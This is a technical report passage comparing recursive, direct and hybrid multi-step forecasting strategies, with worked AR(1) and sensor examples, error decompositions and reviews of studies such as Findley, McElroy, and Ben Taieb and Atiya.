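The worst-case bound assumes that the one-step error is small at the inputs the model receives. Forecasters normally measure that error at real inputs, because the training data contain nothing else. Training a model with the true earlier values as inputs at each step, rather than its own predictions, is called teacher forcing. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) credits the method to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser.

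A model that generates text one word at a time learns to continue sentences that people wrote, but then has to continue its own. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). If the model generates an unusual word, the context may become unlike any in its training data. Its next prediction is then worse, and the errors accumulate.

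In numerical forecasting, the fed-back inputs are smoother than the real data. The station's readings jump from +1 to −2 to +2 to +4, while its recursive forecasts run +2, +1, +0.5. A linear model with the right coefficients works equally well on both kinds of input, because the same coefficients apply everywhere. A flexible model may fit the jumpy windows closely but make arbitrary predictions on smooth ones.

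In a simple example, each value of a series is either +1 or −1 and stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.75. From +1, the best one-step forecast is 0.5, a value that never occurs in the data. One model fits the line ŷ = 0.5y and another fits the curve ŷ = 0.5y³. Both give 0.5 at +1 and −0.5 at −1, so their training errors are identical, and no amount of one-step data can show which model is better. When each model takes its own forecast of 0.5 as input, the line gives 0.25, which is the correct two-step forecast, and the curve gives 0.06.

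Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*, prove this in general for models whose forecasts lead to inputs outside the range of the training data. They also give an example of a harder problem. The true series continues from the observed window (0, 1) with −1, but when the model reaches the same window by feeding back its own prediction, the right continuation is +1. A predicted 0 and an observed 0 can carry different information, since the prediction may be an average of different outcomes. To be right in both cases, a model would need to know which inputs were observed, as well as their values.

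They then tested how far real forecasts drift from the training inputs. They trained a small neural network to predict one step ahead, ran it recursively, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish real input windows from those containing the network's own predictions. On all three datasets, the classifier became more accurate as the number of steps grew. It separated the two kinds of window best on ETTh1, a series of electricity transformer readings, moderately well on a simulated series and poorly on weather data.

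Training a new model on the fed-back windows should reduce the errors if the only problem is that the inputs are unfamiliar. On the simulated and weather data, the new models often matched or beat the original. On ETTh1, where the inputs had drifted furthest, they were much worse. Green and colleagues conclude that predicting from fed-back windows can be a different, and sometimes harder, problem than predicting from real data. A recursive model's one-step accuracy on real data is therefore an incomplete guide to its accuracy when it runs on its own output.

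Exposure bias comes from the training method, so changing that method can reduce it. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, use the training data to correct the errors a model makes when run on its own predictions. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes a method that replaces some of the true inputs with the model's predictions during training.

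## When does theory favour recursion, and when a model for each horizon?

A direct model never takes its own predictions as inputs, but it has to estimate a longer-range relationship from the same data, which is harder. In theory, the choice between the strategies depends mainly on how far the one-step model is from the process that produced the data and on how long the series is.

### When the one-step model is right

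Suppose a series follows an AR(1) with φ = 0.9, mean zero and shock variance 1. The forecaster knows the series is an AR(1) but must estimate φ from 100 observations, and wants a forecast 12 steps ahead. The best forecast multiplies today's value by 0.9¹² = 0.282. The recursive strategy estimates φ and raises it to the twelfth power. The direct strategy regresses each value on the value 12 steps earlier and uses the slope. Both estimates are centred on 0.282 in large samples, but their variances differ.

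The one-step estimate of φ has a variance of about (1 − φ²)/T, where T is the number of observations. Here that is 0.0019, a standard deviation of 0.044. A small error in φ changes φʰ by hφʰ⁻¹ times as much, so the variance of the recursive coefficient is about

h²φ²ʰ⁻²(1 − φ²)/T,

which is 0.027 at 12 steps. The direct slope is nearly the same thing as the sample autocorrelation at lag 12, the correlation between values 12 steps apart. Bartlett's formula, a standard result on autocorrelations, gives its variance for an AR(1):

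(1/T) × [(1 + φ²)(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²) − 2hφ²ʰ].

At 12 steps, the variance of the direct model's coefficient estimate is 0.069 with 100 observations. Its standard deviation is 0.26, almost as large as the coefficient. The direct model would need about 250 observations to match the precision that the recursive model gets from 100.

Estimation adds to the forecast's MSE each variance multiplied by the average squared input, which is the variance of the series, 5.26. This comes to 0.14 for the recursive forecast and 0.36 for the direct forecast. The irreducible error is 4.84, so the total MSEs are about 4.99 and 5.20, which makes the direct forecast's MSE about 4% higher.

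| Horizon | Irreducible error | Added by estimation, recursive | Added by estimation, direct | Direct MSE ÷ recursive MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 4.84 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.23 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 1.08 |

The recursive strategy's estimation error shrinks at long horizons because φ̂ʰ approaches zero whenever φ̂ is below 1. The direct slope does not shrink towards zero in this way, and its estimation error keeps growing towards a limit of 0.50. At 24 steps, always predicting the series' average gives an MSE of 5.26. The recursive forecast is about as accurate, at 5.27, and the direct forecast is worse, at 5.71.

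Most of the direct strategy's loss comes from overlapping errors. The error of a 12-step regression is a sum of 12 shocks. In monthly data, the training row that links one January to the next shares 11 of those shocks with the row that links February to February, so one unusual month affects 12 rows in a similar way. A hundred months contain only about eight separate years. If the errors were independent from row to row, estimation would add only 0.05 to the direct MSE instead of 0.36. A smaller part of the loss comes from having fewer rows, 88 for the direct model against 99 for the one-step model. The formulas above ignore this difference, and allowing for it raises the loss from 4% to about 5%.

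These are large-sample approximations, and 100 observations is not many. For example, they ignore that least squares tends to underestimate φ in short series. *Direct Autoregressive Predictors for Multistep Prediction* (Bhansali, 1997) derives the large-sample distributions of both kinds of coefficient for autoregressions with any finite number of lags.

The loss also depends on how persistent the series is. With φ = 0.5, the 12-step recursive coefficient is correctly practically zero, while the direct slope still includes sampling noise. But the direct strategy loses less than 2%, because little dependence is left to estimate at that horizon.

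Recursion keeps its advantage when the model has too many lags, because such a model is still correctly specified: the extra coefficients can be zero. Greenaway-McGrevy (2013), in *Multistep Prediction of Panel Vector Autoregressive Processes*, found the same for panels, in which several variables are observed for many units such as firms or countries. Direct forecasts have a larger MSE than recursive ones when the fitted model has at least as many lags as the true process.

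### When the one-step model leaves something out

Suppose a sensor records a signal that follows an AR(1) with φ = 0.95, and each reading contains an independent measurement error. The signal and the error each have variance 1, so the readings have variance 2, half of it noise. The forecaster fits an AR(1) to the readings to predict the reading six steps ahead. For now, assume the series is long enough that estimation variance is negligible.

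Half of a reading's variance comes from the signal, which fades by 5% per step, so the correlation between readings k steps apart is 0.5 × 0.95ᵏ. The one-step coefficient is therefore 0.475, and the correct six-step coefficient, which a direct model estimates, is 0.5 × 0.95⁶ = 0.368. The recursive model instead uses 0.475⁶ = 0.5⁶ × 0.95⁶ = 0.011. It applies the factor of 0.5 for measurement error six times, although the error enters today's reading only once.

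Findley (1983), in *On Using a Different Time Series Forecasting Model for Each Forecast Lead*, gives the cost of this mistake. If ρₕ is the autocorrelation at lag h, the recursive AR(1) forecast has an MSE that exceeds the direct one by

(ρ₁ʰ − ρₕ)² × the variance of the series.

In the sensor example, this is (0.011 − 0.368)² × 2 = 0.25. The direct MSE is 1.73 and the recursive MSE is 1.98, which is about 15% higher and barely below the 2.00 from predicting the average.

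The penalty is largest at intermediate horizons. It is 6% at two steps, 15% at six, 8% at twelve and 2% at 24. At two steps, the recursive model has applied the wrong discount only twice. At 24 steps, even the right forecast is close to the average, so the recursive model's early return to the average adds little error. Chevillon also concludes that, for stationary series in general, direct forecasting can help but the gains fade as the horizon grows.

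A forecaster can also repair the one-step model by adding lags, so that it averages over several readings and filters out some of the measurement error.

| Lags in the model | Recursive MSE, h = 6 | Direct MSE, h = 6 | Recursive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 1.73 | 15% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.65 | 11% |
| 4 | 1.64 | 1.60 | 2% |
| Whole past | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0% |

A recursive model with four lags beats a direct model with one or two. Four lags remove most of the penalty for misspecification, but not all, because no finite number of lags describes these readings exactly. Longer models have more coefficients to estimate, which increases estimation error in a short series.

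With 100 observations and one lag, both problems are present. By Bartlett's general formula, the variance of the direct coefficient is about 0.042, which adds 0.08 to the direct MSE. The recursive coefficient is so close to zero that estimating it adds almost nothing to the recursive MSE. The total MSE is then about 1.81 for the direct strategy and 1.98 for the recursive one, so the direct strategy's advantage falls from 15% to 9%. By the same arithmetic, the direct strategy would have the lower MSE with as few as 35 observations, although large-sample formulas aren't reliable for so short a series.

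The penalty varies greatly between processes. Suppose each value is a shock plus a fraction of the previous shock, so that values two steps apart are unrelated. The right two-step coefficient is then zero, but a recursive AR(1) uses ρ₁², the square of the one-step autocorrelation. Since ρ₁ can't exceed 0.5 in size for such a series, the recursive MSE is at most about 6% above the direct one. The penalty is much larger for Patton and Timmermann's series, which has coefficients of 0.1 on the latest value and 0.8 on the one before. Its autocorrelations are 0.5 at one step and 0.85 at two, so a recursive AR(1) uses a two-step coefficient of 0.25 when the right one is 0.85. The recursive MSE is 64% of the series variance, 2.3 times the direct MSE of 28%.

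Sometimes no one-lag model can produce the right forecast by iteration. If a series follows yₜ = −0.5yₜ₋₂ + εₜ, values two steps apart have a correlation of −0.5. A direct two-step model uses −0.5 as its coefficient, and its MSE is 75% of the series' variance. A recursive AR(1) squares its coefficient to forecast two steps ahead, and a square can't be negative. Its best coefficient is therefore zero, which amounts to predicting the average. Findley noted that the same problem arises at every even horizon with a negative autocorrelation.

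### From Cox to the choice of fitting criterion

According to Chevillon's survey, Cox's 1961 paper compared an autoregressive forecast with exponential smoothing, an average that gives recent values more weight. Cox showed that if the mean of a series can shift, the parameters of the forecasting formula should depend on the horizon. He suggested combining the two forecasts with weights that change with the horizon.

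In the early 1970s, Klein and others proposed keeping one model for all horizons but choosing its parameters to minimize the errors several steps ahead. Johnston showed in 1974 that this is inefficient when the model is correct, because the variance of the estimates increases, or at best stays the same, as the fitting horizon gets longer. In the AR(1) example with φ = 0.9, fitting the 12-step coefficient and taking its twelfth root gives an estimate of φ with about 2.5 times the variance of the ordinary one-step estimate. Chevillon concludes that a multi-step fit of this kind can help only if the model is misspecified, if the gain comes from small-sample effects, or if the forecaster changes what is being estimated.

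Findley started from misspecification and proposed a separate model for each horizon, with its own coefficients and number of lags. He tested this on two well-known series, 226 temperature readings from a chemical process and 100 annual sunspot counts. For each origin and horizon, he chose the number of lags using a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes extra lags, then compared the errors with those of an iterated one-step model.

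| Horizon | Temperature: recursive ÷ direct root MSE | Sunspots: recursive ÷ direct root MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.001 | 0.994 |
| 5 | 1.036 | 1.026 |
| 10 | 1.043 | 1.106 |

These are ratios of root MSEs, so the ratio of 1.106 for sunspots means an MSE about 22% higher. But it was calculated from only 11 neighbouring origins, and the errors of ten-year forecasts made in neighbouring years are strongly correlated. Two lags were always enough for the temperatures. For sunspots, the chosen number of lags ranged from two to eight and depended mainly on the horizon, which suggests that no short autoregression described the series well.

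Findley also used direct models to check the recursive one. A one-step model implies an error variance at each horizon, and a direct regression's errors on the training data give another estimate of that variance. This estimate tends to be too low because the regression is fitted to the same data. If it is nevertheless higher than the variance the one-step model implies, the one-step model is probably misspecified. For the sunspots at five and ten years ahead, this happened at 10 of the 11 origins.

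Ing (2003), in *Multistep Prediction in Autoregressive Processes*, derived large-sample MSEs for both strategies when a forecaster fits an autoregression with k lags to a stationary series. Chevillon summarizes the results in terms of p, the true number of lags. If k is at least p, recursion has the lower MSE, and the MSE of both strategies falls as k decreases towards p. If k is less than p, the direct strategy has the lower MSE in the limit. Ing also gives two examples in which results for stationary series do not hold for nonstationary ones.

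This result seems to favour direct forecasts in practice, because few real series follow an autoregression with a small number of lags. Marcellino and colleagues describe this as the usual conclusion of the theoretical literature, but in their own comparison on US economic series, recursive forecasts were usually more accurate. Both can be true, because a model can be wrong by so little that the direct strategy's extra estimation variance outweighs the bias it removes. The forecaster can't work out from the theory how wrong the model is.

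Recursive and direct forecasts can differ because they use different models, different parameter values or different formulas for turning parameters into forecasts. McElroy (2015), in *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?*, held the model fixed and varied the other two. In a linear model with the same parameters and the whole past of the series, the two formulas give exactly the same forecast. This is because today's forecast for the day after tomorrow equals the average of the forecasts that could be made tomorrow, and in a linear model, substituting tomorrow's forecast into the formula gives that average. With a finite past the formulas can differ, but the differences were minute even with three or four observations.

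The difference therefore comes mainly from whether the model is fitted to minimise the one-step or the h-step error. The temperature station from the start of this report is an example with one lag. The direct three-step coefficient was 0.25, whose cube root is 0.63, so a recursive forecast with φ = 0.63 instead of the fitted 0.5 would equal the direct forecast for day 11. The two strategies differ there only in the value of φ. No real φ would match the direct forecast for day 10, because the direct two-step coefficient was −0.08 and the square of a real number cannot be negative.

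McElroy's real-data example is the logarithm of monthly US sales of women's clothing. He fitted a standard seasonal model with two parameters to the data from 1992–2001 and forecast the next 72 months. With the same parameters, the direct and recursive forecasts never differed by more than 0.0002, on a series that ranges from 7.5 to 8.5. Fitting the model to 12-step errors changed the parameters from 0.39 and 0.45 to 0.07 and 0.91, and made the forecasts visibly flatter and less accurate than those from the model fitted to one-step errors. McElroy warns against generalizing from one dataset, since a different test period could reverse the result.

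He also calculated forecast errors in the limit of a long series when the model is wrong. In one exercise the true process was the same seasonal model, and the forecaster fitted one of seven other two-parameter seasonal models. At 12 months, fitting to 12-month errors gave the lower MSE, though usually not by much. At one month, fitting to one-month errors was better, and for some models far better. In a second exercise, without seasonality, fitting to two-step errors gave only tiny gains at two steps.

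A model fitted to one horizon may thus forecast poorly at others, so the direct strategy needs a new fit for each horizon. A forecaster who wants one set of parameters for all horizons usually does best with the one-step fit. McElroy observes that parameters fitted to long horizons tend to produce more conservative forecasts, which rely more on the distant past. This makes forecasts better when a pattern persists through short-lived swings and worse when the series has just entered a new phase, and the forecaster can't know in advance which is happening.

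### Is recursion biased and direct forecasting variable?

A common textbook rule is that recursive forecasts have high bias and low variance, and direct forecasts the reverse. The two linear examples fit this rule, since the direct forecasts were more variable in the AR(1) with φ = 0.9 and the recursive forecasts were biased in the sensor example. The rule may fail for flexible models, because a neural network can have almost no bias at one step and still be very sensitive to the training sample.

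Ben Taieb and Atiya work out the two-step case, in which the variance of the recursive forecast combines the variation the model adds at the second step with the variation carried over from the first. Suppose forecasts from different samples have a standard deviation of 0.3 at each of the two points where the model is applied, and the model's slope is 0.8. Ignoring curvature, the variance at two steps is 0.3² + (0.8 × 0.3)² = 0.15 if the two errors are unrelated, and (0.3 + 0.24)² = 0.29 if they always go in the same direction. A steeper slope would make both larger. A direct model has only the variation of its own fit, so whether its variance is lower depends on how large that variation is.

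To measure bias and variance, one needs many samples from a known process, so Ben Taieb and Atiya simulated three:

- a process with two lags whose coefficients change smoothly as the latest value moves from low to high;
- a nonlinear process that other researchers had obtained by fitting a small neural network to the annual sunspot numbers;
- a linear autoregression with six lags, also fitted to the sunspot numbers.

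For each process they generated 2,000 series each of 50, 100 and 400 observations. They trained a nearest-neighbour model and a neural network with up to five hidden units on every series. The nearest-neighbour model finds the past windows most similar to the current one and averages what followed them. They used cross-validation to choose the number of lags and the complexity of each model. They measured variance from the spread of the forecasts that the 2,000 series gave for the same test input, and bias by comparing the average of those forecasts with the true expected value, which came from 30,000 simulated futures.

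The recursive strategy generally had the highest variance, and on most processes its variance rose markedly with the horizon. Its bias was sometimes the highest of the strategies compared and sometimes the lowest. The rule that recursion has high bias and low variance therefore did not hold in general.

The claim about direct forecasting held up better. With 400 observations, the direct strategy generally had the smallest bias, and it improved consistently relative to the other strategies as the series grew longer. Its variance was often high when the model was a neural network, which Ben Taieb and Atiya attribute to fitting each horizon separately. They say it does worse in short series partly because it has fewer training rows. With 50 observations, two lags and a horizon of ten, the direct model has 39 rows and the one-step model has 48.

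With the neural network, recursion did well on the linear process and on the one generated by a neural network. The network could represent the true one-step rule of both, so iterating it was consistent with how the data arose. This agrees with the linear theory, in which recursion does better if the one-step model is well specified. The form of the nearest-neighbour model does not match any of the three processes. The model also does not use the linearity of the third process, so it lacks the precision of a single well-estimated coefficient.

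Ben Taieb and Atiya had to plot squared bias and variance separately from total MSE because the noise masked much of the difference between strategies. Even when one strategy estimates the expected value clearly better, the forecast errors a user sees can be only modestly smaller.

### Splitting the bias from the variance again

Green and colleagues (2025) challenge the same rule with an error decomposition that replaces the squared bias with a structural gap. The gap is the squared distance between the best possible forecast and the best forecast that a class of models can produce with ideal parameters. It isolates the error due to the form of the model from the error due to estimating it.

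Green and colleagues argue that for linear models the structural gap is the same under both strategies. Their proof covers a model with two lags and a forecast two steps ahead. Iterating ŷₜ₊₁ = b₁yₜ + b₂yₜ₋₁ once gives

ŷₜ₊₂ = (b₁² + b₂)yₜ + b₁b₂yₜ₋₁.

A direct model has two free coefficients, c₁ and c₂. A recursive model with coefficients b₁ and b₂ gives the same two-step forecast if b₂ = c₁ − b₁² and b₁ solves the cubic equation b₁³ − c₁b₁ + c₂ = 0. A cubic with real coefficients always has a real solution, so the two strategies can represent the same set of two-step forecasts.

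This proof does not cover all linear models, although the paper's abstract states the result without restriction. With one lag, the two-step recursive coefficient is b², which can't be negative and so can't match a negative direct coefficient. The series with a two-step correlation of −0.5 and the station's fitted coefficient of −0.08 are both counterexamples.

Even where the structural gap is zero, the recursive strategy as people normally use it can remain biased. The zero gap concerns the best recursive model for the two-step error, whereas ordinary training finds the best model for the one-step error. In the sensor example with two lags, the best direct two-step coefficients are 0.32 and 0.28. The only one-step model that reproduces them by iteration has b₁ = −0.81 and b₂ = −0.34. It is a poor one-step model because it predicts that a low reading will follow a high one, and its one-step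 MSE is 6.2, three times that of predicting the average. Training on one-step errors instead gives coefficients of 0.34 and 0.29 and a one-step MSE of 1.42, but iterating that model gives a biased two-step forecast.

For nonlinear models, Green and colleagues show that the gap can favour either strategy. Their example adds a product term to the one-step model:

ŷₜ₊₁ = b₁yₜ + b₂yₜ₋₁ + b₃yₜyₜ₋₁.

A one-step model with terms in yₜ, yₜ₋₁ and yₜyₜ₋₁ shows how either method can be more accurate. Iterating it gives a two-step forecast with five terms, because feeding the prediction back also produces yₜ² and yₜ²yₜ₋₁. A direct model of the original form has only three terms. If the true two-step relationship involves yₜ², the recursive model may come closer to it. But the recursive model's five coefficients depend on only three parameters, so they can't vary independently, and for other relationships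 the direct model is closer.

The paper misprints two of the five coefficients. Substitution gives b₁² + b₂ for yₜ and b₁b₂ for yₜ₋₁, not b₁ + b₂² and 2b₁b₂. The appendix on the simulation repeats the error, so it is unclear whether the simulation used the right coefficients. The algebraic point holds either way, but only if the direct model has the same form as the one-step model. A direct model with all five terms could represent everything the recursive one can, and more, but it would require estimating five coefficients instead of three.

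For the AR(1) with φ = 0.9 and 100 observations, the amplification factor that Green and colleagues derive for recursion is 12² × 0.9²² = 14.2 at 12 steps, which turns the 0.01 that estimation adds at one step into the 0.14 found earlier. The direct strategy's variance also grows with the horizon and is larger here, at about 0.36, so a large factor does not mean that the direct strategy is less variable. Their simple expression for the direct variance, the h-step error variance times the number of coefficients divided by the number of rows, gives only 0.05 because it assumes independent errors, while the h-step errors overlap. Using it here would wrongly favour the direct strategy on variance.

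In their simulations of linear processes observed with measurement error, recursion tended to do better when the shocks to the process were large relative to the measurement error, and direct forecasting tended to do better when the measurement error dominated. The sensor example belongs to the second group.

Their explanation in terms of irreducible noise is less convincing. They treat as irreducible the error of a model that applies the signal's true coefficients to the noisy readings. For the sensor, that model multiplies the latest reading by 0.95 and has a one-step MSE of 2.00, no better than predicting the average. A fitted model with two lags achieves 1.42, which means much of that error is avoidable.

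Green and colleagues also ran a test on real data, using ETTm1, a series of electricity transformer readings from the same family as ETTh1. They trained small neural networks to forecast two steps ahead from the last 50 readings, with 50 random seeds at each of several sample sizes. They used the first 60% of the series for training and the rest for testing. The networks had only two hidden units, deliberately too few for the problem, so that the model's form would matter more than the amount of data. The recursive networks had consistently lower training and test errors than the direct ones, but their test errors varied more from seed to seed at every sample size. Green and colleagues interpret this as lower bias combined with higher variance, the opposite of the rule.

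The test is narrower than that interpretation suggests. The variance it measures is the spread of the MSE across random seeds, whereas estimation variance is the spread of the forecasts themselves across training samples. Neither network matches this report's definition of its strategy. The "direct" one produces both steps at once, which makes it a joint model whose two outputs share two hidden units. The "recursive" one feeds its first prediction back, but Green and colleagues trained it on the two-step forecasts, so it could learn parameters that work well when iterated, as the absurd one-step model does for the sensor. Training a network only to predict the next reading would not select for such parameters.

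## What strategies lie between the two?

Suppose a shopkeeper has 120 monthly sales figures and wants to forecast each of the next 12 months from the latest 12 values. The recursive strategy trains one model on 108 rows and feeds its predictions back as inputs 11 times. The direct strategy trains a separate model for each month, with 108 rows for the first month and 97 for the last, and doesn't use predictions as inputs. Strategies between the two vary in how many models they train, how many months each model predicts, and whether predictions become inputs.

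### One model for several months

The joint strategy trains one model with 12 outputs. Each training row pairs 12 consecutive months with the 12 that followed, which leaves 97 rows. Training minimises the squared error averaged over all the outputs.

Fitting a linear joint model by least squares gives the same forecasts as fitting 12 direct regressions to the same rows, because least squares chooses the coefficients of each output separately. The joint strategy differs from the direct one only if the outputs share something, such as the hidden units of a neural network. A network with 12 inputs, two hidden units and one output has 29 parameters, so 12 direct networks have 348. A joint network has 62 because its 12 outputs share two hidden units.

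Ben Taieb and Atiya measure how much data a strategy has by dividing the number of training errors by the number of parameters. The joint network has 97 × 12 = 1,164 errors, or about 19 per parameter, while the direct network for month 12 has about three per parameter. The ratio exaggerates the joint network's advantage, because the errors for neighbouring months in one row come largely from the same shocks. Still, in their simulations the joint strategy generally had a lower variance than the others, and they recommend it for short series and long horizons.

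Its weakness was a large bias in the first few steps, because long horizons, where errors are usually larger, dominate the average that training minimises. If sales follow a random walk, month 1 accounts for only about 1% of the total squared error of the best forecasts. Sharing also reduces flexibility. A nearest-neighbour model that forecasts all 12 months together must use the same number of neighbours for each, although a few close matches may suit month 1 and a broad average month 12.

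Forecasting in blocks is a compromise between the joint and direct strategies. The shopkeeper can train three models with four outputs each, one for months 1–4, one for months 5–8 and one for months 9–12. Ben Taieb and colleagues call this strategy DIRMO. Blocks of one month give the direct strategy, and a single block of 12 months gives the joint strategy. Forecasts from separate models can still be inconsistent, but only at the two joins between blocks. The shopkeeper also has to choose the block size, and trying every size that divides 12 evenly means training 28 models, more than any single strategy needs.

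Alternatively, the shopkeeper can train one four-output model and apply it three times, a strategy called RecMO (recursive multi-output). Predictions become inputs only twice. The third application uses eight predictions and four readings as inputs, whereas the last step of the ordinary recursive strategy uses 11 predictions and one reading. For a nonlinear model the plug-in bias remains, because the second and third applications still take averages as inputs.

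Overall, Ben Taieb and Atiya recommend training a model for each month to predict that month and its immediate neighbours. The model for month 6, for example, also learns to predict months 5 and 7. This kept much of the joint strategy's low variance without its large bias at short horizons.

### A new model that also sees the earlier predictions

DirRec, short for direct-recursive, trains a new model for each month and gives it the predictions for all the earlier months as extra inputs. The model for month 12 has 23 inputs, made up of 12 readings and 11 predictions. That is a lot for 97 training rows, and Ben Taieb and Atiya note that the strategy needs a way to discard inputs.

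Descriptions of DirRec differ on whether each model is trained on the real values of the intermediate months or on predictions of them, and this choice changes how the strategy behaves. Ben Taieb and colleagues write the training equation with the real values. The model for month 12 is then a one-step model with 23 lags, and DirRec becomes the recursive strategy with more lags in the model at each step. Ben Taieb and Atiya use the predictions of the models for earlier months, so each new model can learn how far to rely on them. If all the models are linear, however, those predictions are weighted sums of readings that the new model already has, so they add no information and DirRec gives the same forecasts as the direct strategy.

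Sorjamaa and Lendasse introduced the DirRec strategy in *Time Series Prediction using DirRec Strategy* (2006). They tested it with a nearest-neighbour model on 100-step forecasts of Polish electricity load and Santa Fe A, a standard test series.

| Strategy | Santa Fe, average test error | Electricity load, average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 3379 | 0.0318 |
| Direct | 1057 | 0.0124 |
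| DirRec | 850 | 0.0098 |

DirRec's error was about 20% below the direct strategy's on both series. But the electricity test set has only 201 values, enough for about two separate 100-step forecasts. Sorjamaa and Lendasse also state that DirRec always accumulates less error than recursion because real measurements remain among its inputs, but this fails when a series follows an AR(1) and training uses the real intermediate values. In that case, each model after the first puts all its weight on the latest input, which is a prediction, and none on the measurements.

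### Correcting a recursive forecast

Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2012), in *Recursive and direct multi-step forecasting*, proposed a strategy called rectify, which uses direct models to remove the bias from recursive forecasts. The shopkeeper fits a linear one-step model, runs it 12 months forward from every past month with enough data before and after it, and records the errors. For each horizon, she then trains a second model to predict the error from the last 12 readings available when the forecast starts. The final forecast is the recursive forecast plus the predicted error.

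Rectify can improve on the direct forecast only if its corrections differ in form from the linear base model or are constrained in some way. Plain linear regressions on the same inputs reproduce the direct forecast. In the sensor example with one lag, the best 12-step coefficient is 0.270, while iterating the one-step model gives a coefficient of practically zero. Regressing the iterated forecast's errors on the latest reading gives a slope of 0.270, and adding this correction back gives exactly the direct forecast.

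Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2014), in *Boosting multi-step autoregressive forecasts*, combine the recursive and direct strategies. At each horizon, they take the errors of the recursive linear forecast and fit a smooth curved surface to them as a function of each pair of lags. They keep the pair that best explains the errors, add a fraction of its fit to the forecast, and repeat on the remaining errors. With 12 lags there are 66 pairs, so one round over 12 horizons takes 792 fits. With no rounds, the forecast is the recursive one. The number of rounds controls the balance between bias and variance, and the forecaster can choose it by cross-validation.

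The 2012 paper tested rectify on simulated series and on series from two forecasting competitions. Rectify always performed better than, or comparably to, the better of recursive and direct forecasting, so it is a cautious default when the forecaster can't tell which strategy suits the series. Rectify assumes that the recursive forecast is biased and fairly stable, which is usually true with a linear base model. It may not be true with a recursive neural network, and then correcting for bias addresses the wrong error.

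### Averaging the two forecasts

The simplest mixture is a weighted average of a recursive and a direct forecast. Suppose the recursive forecast is always 1 too low, and the direct forecast is 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chances. Each adds 1 to the irreducible mean squared error. Their equally weighted average is right or 1 too low with equal chances, so it adds only 0.5.

With one lag and 120 sensor readings, the large-sample formulas give 12-step MSEs of 2.00 for the recursive forecast, 1.94 for the direct forecast and 1.91 for their equal-weight average. The best possible weights, about 64% on the direct forecast, also give 1.91. The average beats both forecasts because one errs through bias and the other through estimation variance, and these errors are unrelated. With unrelated errors, an equal-weight average beats the better forecast only if the worse one adds less than three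 times as much to the MSE.

Averaging the recursive and direct forecasts doesn't improve on recursion when the one-step model is right. For the AR(1) with φ = 0.9 and 100 observations, estimation adds 0.14 to the recursive MSE at 12 steps, 0.36 to the direct MSE, and 0.20 to the MSE of the average. The average does worse than recursion because, in large samples, the direct estimate equals the recursive one plus unrelated noise.

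Averages of recursive and direct forecasts have done well in practice. *Evaluation of deep learning models for multi-step ahead time series prediction* (2021) cites earlier work in which combining the two strategies beat either one alone, using a kind of neural network that trains quickly. *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling* (In and Jung, 2022) describes the winning entry in the M5 forecasting competition, a plain average of direct and recursive models, and credits its accuracy to "complementary effects".

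For the shopkeeper's 12-month forecast, the strategies compare as follows.

| Strategy | Models | Feedback steps by month 12 | Training rows per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 1 | 11 | 108 |
| Direct | 12 | 0 | 108 falling to 97 |
| Joint | 1 | 0 | 97, each with 12 targets |
| Three four-output models (DIRMO) | 3 | 0 | 105, 101 and 97, each with 4 targets |
| One four-output model, applied three times (RecMO) | 1 | 2 | 105, each with 4 targets |
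| DirRec | 12 | 11 | 108 falling to 97 |
| Rectify | 13 | 11, in the recursive part only | 108 for the base, 108 falling to 97 for the corrections |
| Average of recursive and direct | 12 | 11, in the recursive half only | 108 falling to 97 |

The average needs 12 models because the recursive half can reuse the direct model for month 1.

### Training a recursive model for long horizons

A forecaster can also keep a single recursive model and change how she trains it. She can run the model for 12 steps on its own predictions from each of the 97 possible starting points, and minimise the error averaged over the whole run, or rollout, instead of the one-step error. A parameter affects the prediction for month 12 through every earlier prediction, so training has to trace its effect back through all the steps. For neural networks, this is called backpropagation through time.

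For the sensor with one lag and a very long series, whole-rollout training changes the coefficient from 0.475 to about 0.84.

| Horizon | MSE, trained on one-step errors | MSE, trained on the whole rollout | MSE, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.82 | 1.55 |
| 6 | 1.98 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.85 |

Averaged over the 12 horizons, the recursive MSE falls from 1.91 to 1.78, against 1.73 for direct forecasts, but the one-step forecast is 17% worse than before. One coefficient can't fit both the sharp first-step drop in correlation caused by measurement error and the slow decline after it. Ben Taieb and Atiya found the same pattern in simulations, where whole-rollout training gave low variance and a high bias at short horizons. The joint strategy was generally less biased because it doesn't have to produce every forecast by iterating one rule.

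They also tested a version that trains separate parameters for each horizon but still iterates the model. It beat ordinary recursion at long horizons, mostly because its variance was lower, but it was never the best strategy. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, lists this kind of training among the standard variants of recursion.

Long rollouts are also hard to optimise. The effect of the first prediction on the twelfth is a product of 11 slopes. If each slope is 0.5, the product is about 0.0005, so this effect has almost no influence on training. If each is 1.5, the product is about 86, and a small change in a parameter can change the later predictions drastically.

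Even a successful rollout can produce blurred forecasts. Suppose sales will jump by 10 in either month 6 or month 7, with equal chances. A forecast that puts the whole jump in month 6 is perfect half the time and has a squared error of 100 in each month the other half, so its expected total is 100. A forecast of 5 in each month always has a total of 50. Training on squared error therefore favours two half-sized jumps, even though actual sales never follow that pattern. This is the right forecast if the shopkeeper wants the average outcome, but it would mislead her if she wants a typical one. Joint and direct models trained on squared error blur in the same way, but a recursive model also uses its blurred values as inputs to later forecasts.

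Ben Taieb and colleagues describe a different way to choose the number of neighbours in nearest-neighbour models, which can limit the smoothing. They attach the forecast to the end of the series and check whether the combined series keeps the original autocorrelation pattern. This method favours forecasts that resemble the series, which may not have the lowest squared error.

Scheduled sampling addresses exposure bias by randomly choosing, at each training step, whether to give the model the real previous value or its own prediction. Training begins with real values, and the share of predictions rises as the model improves. This gradually exposes the model to its own errors before it has to rely on its own output.

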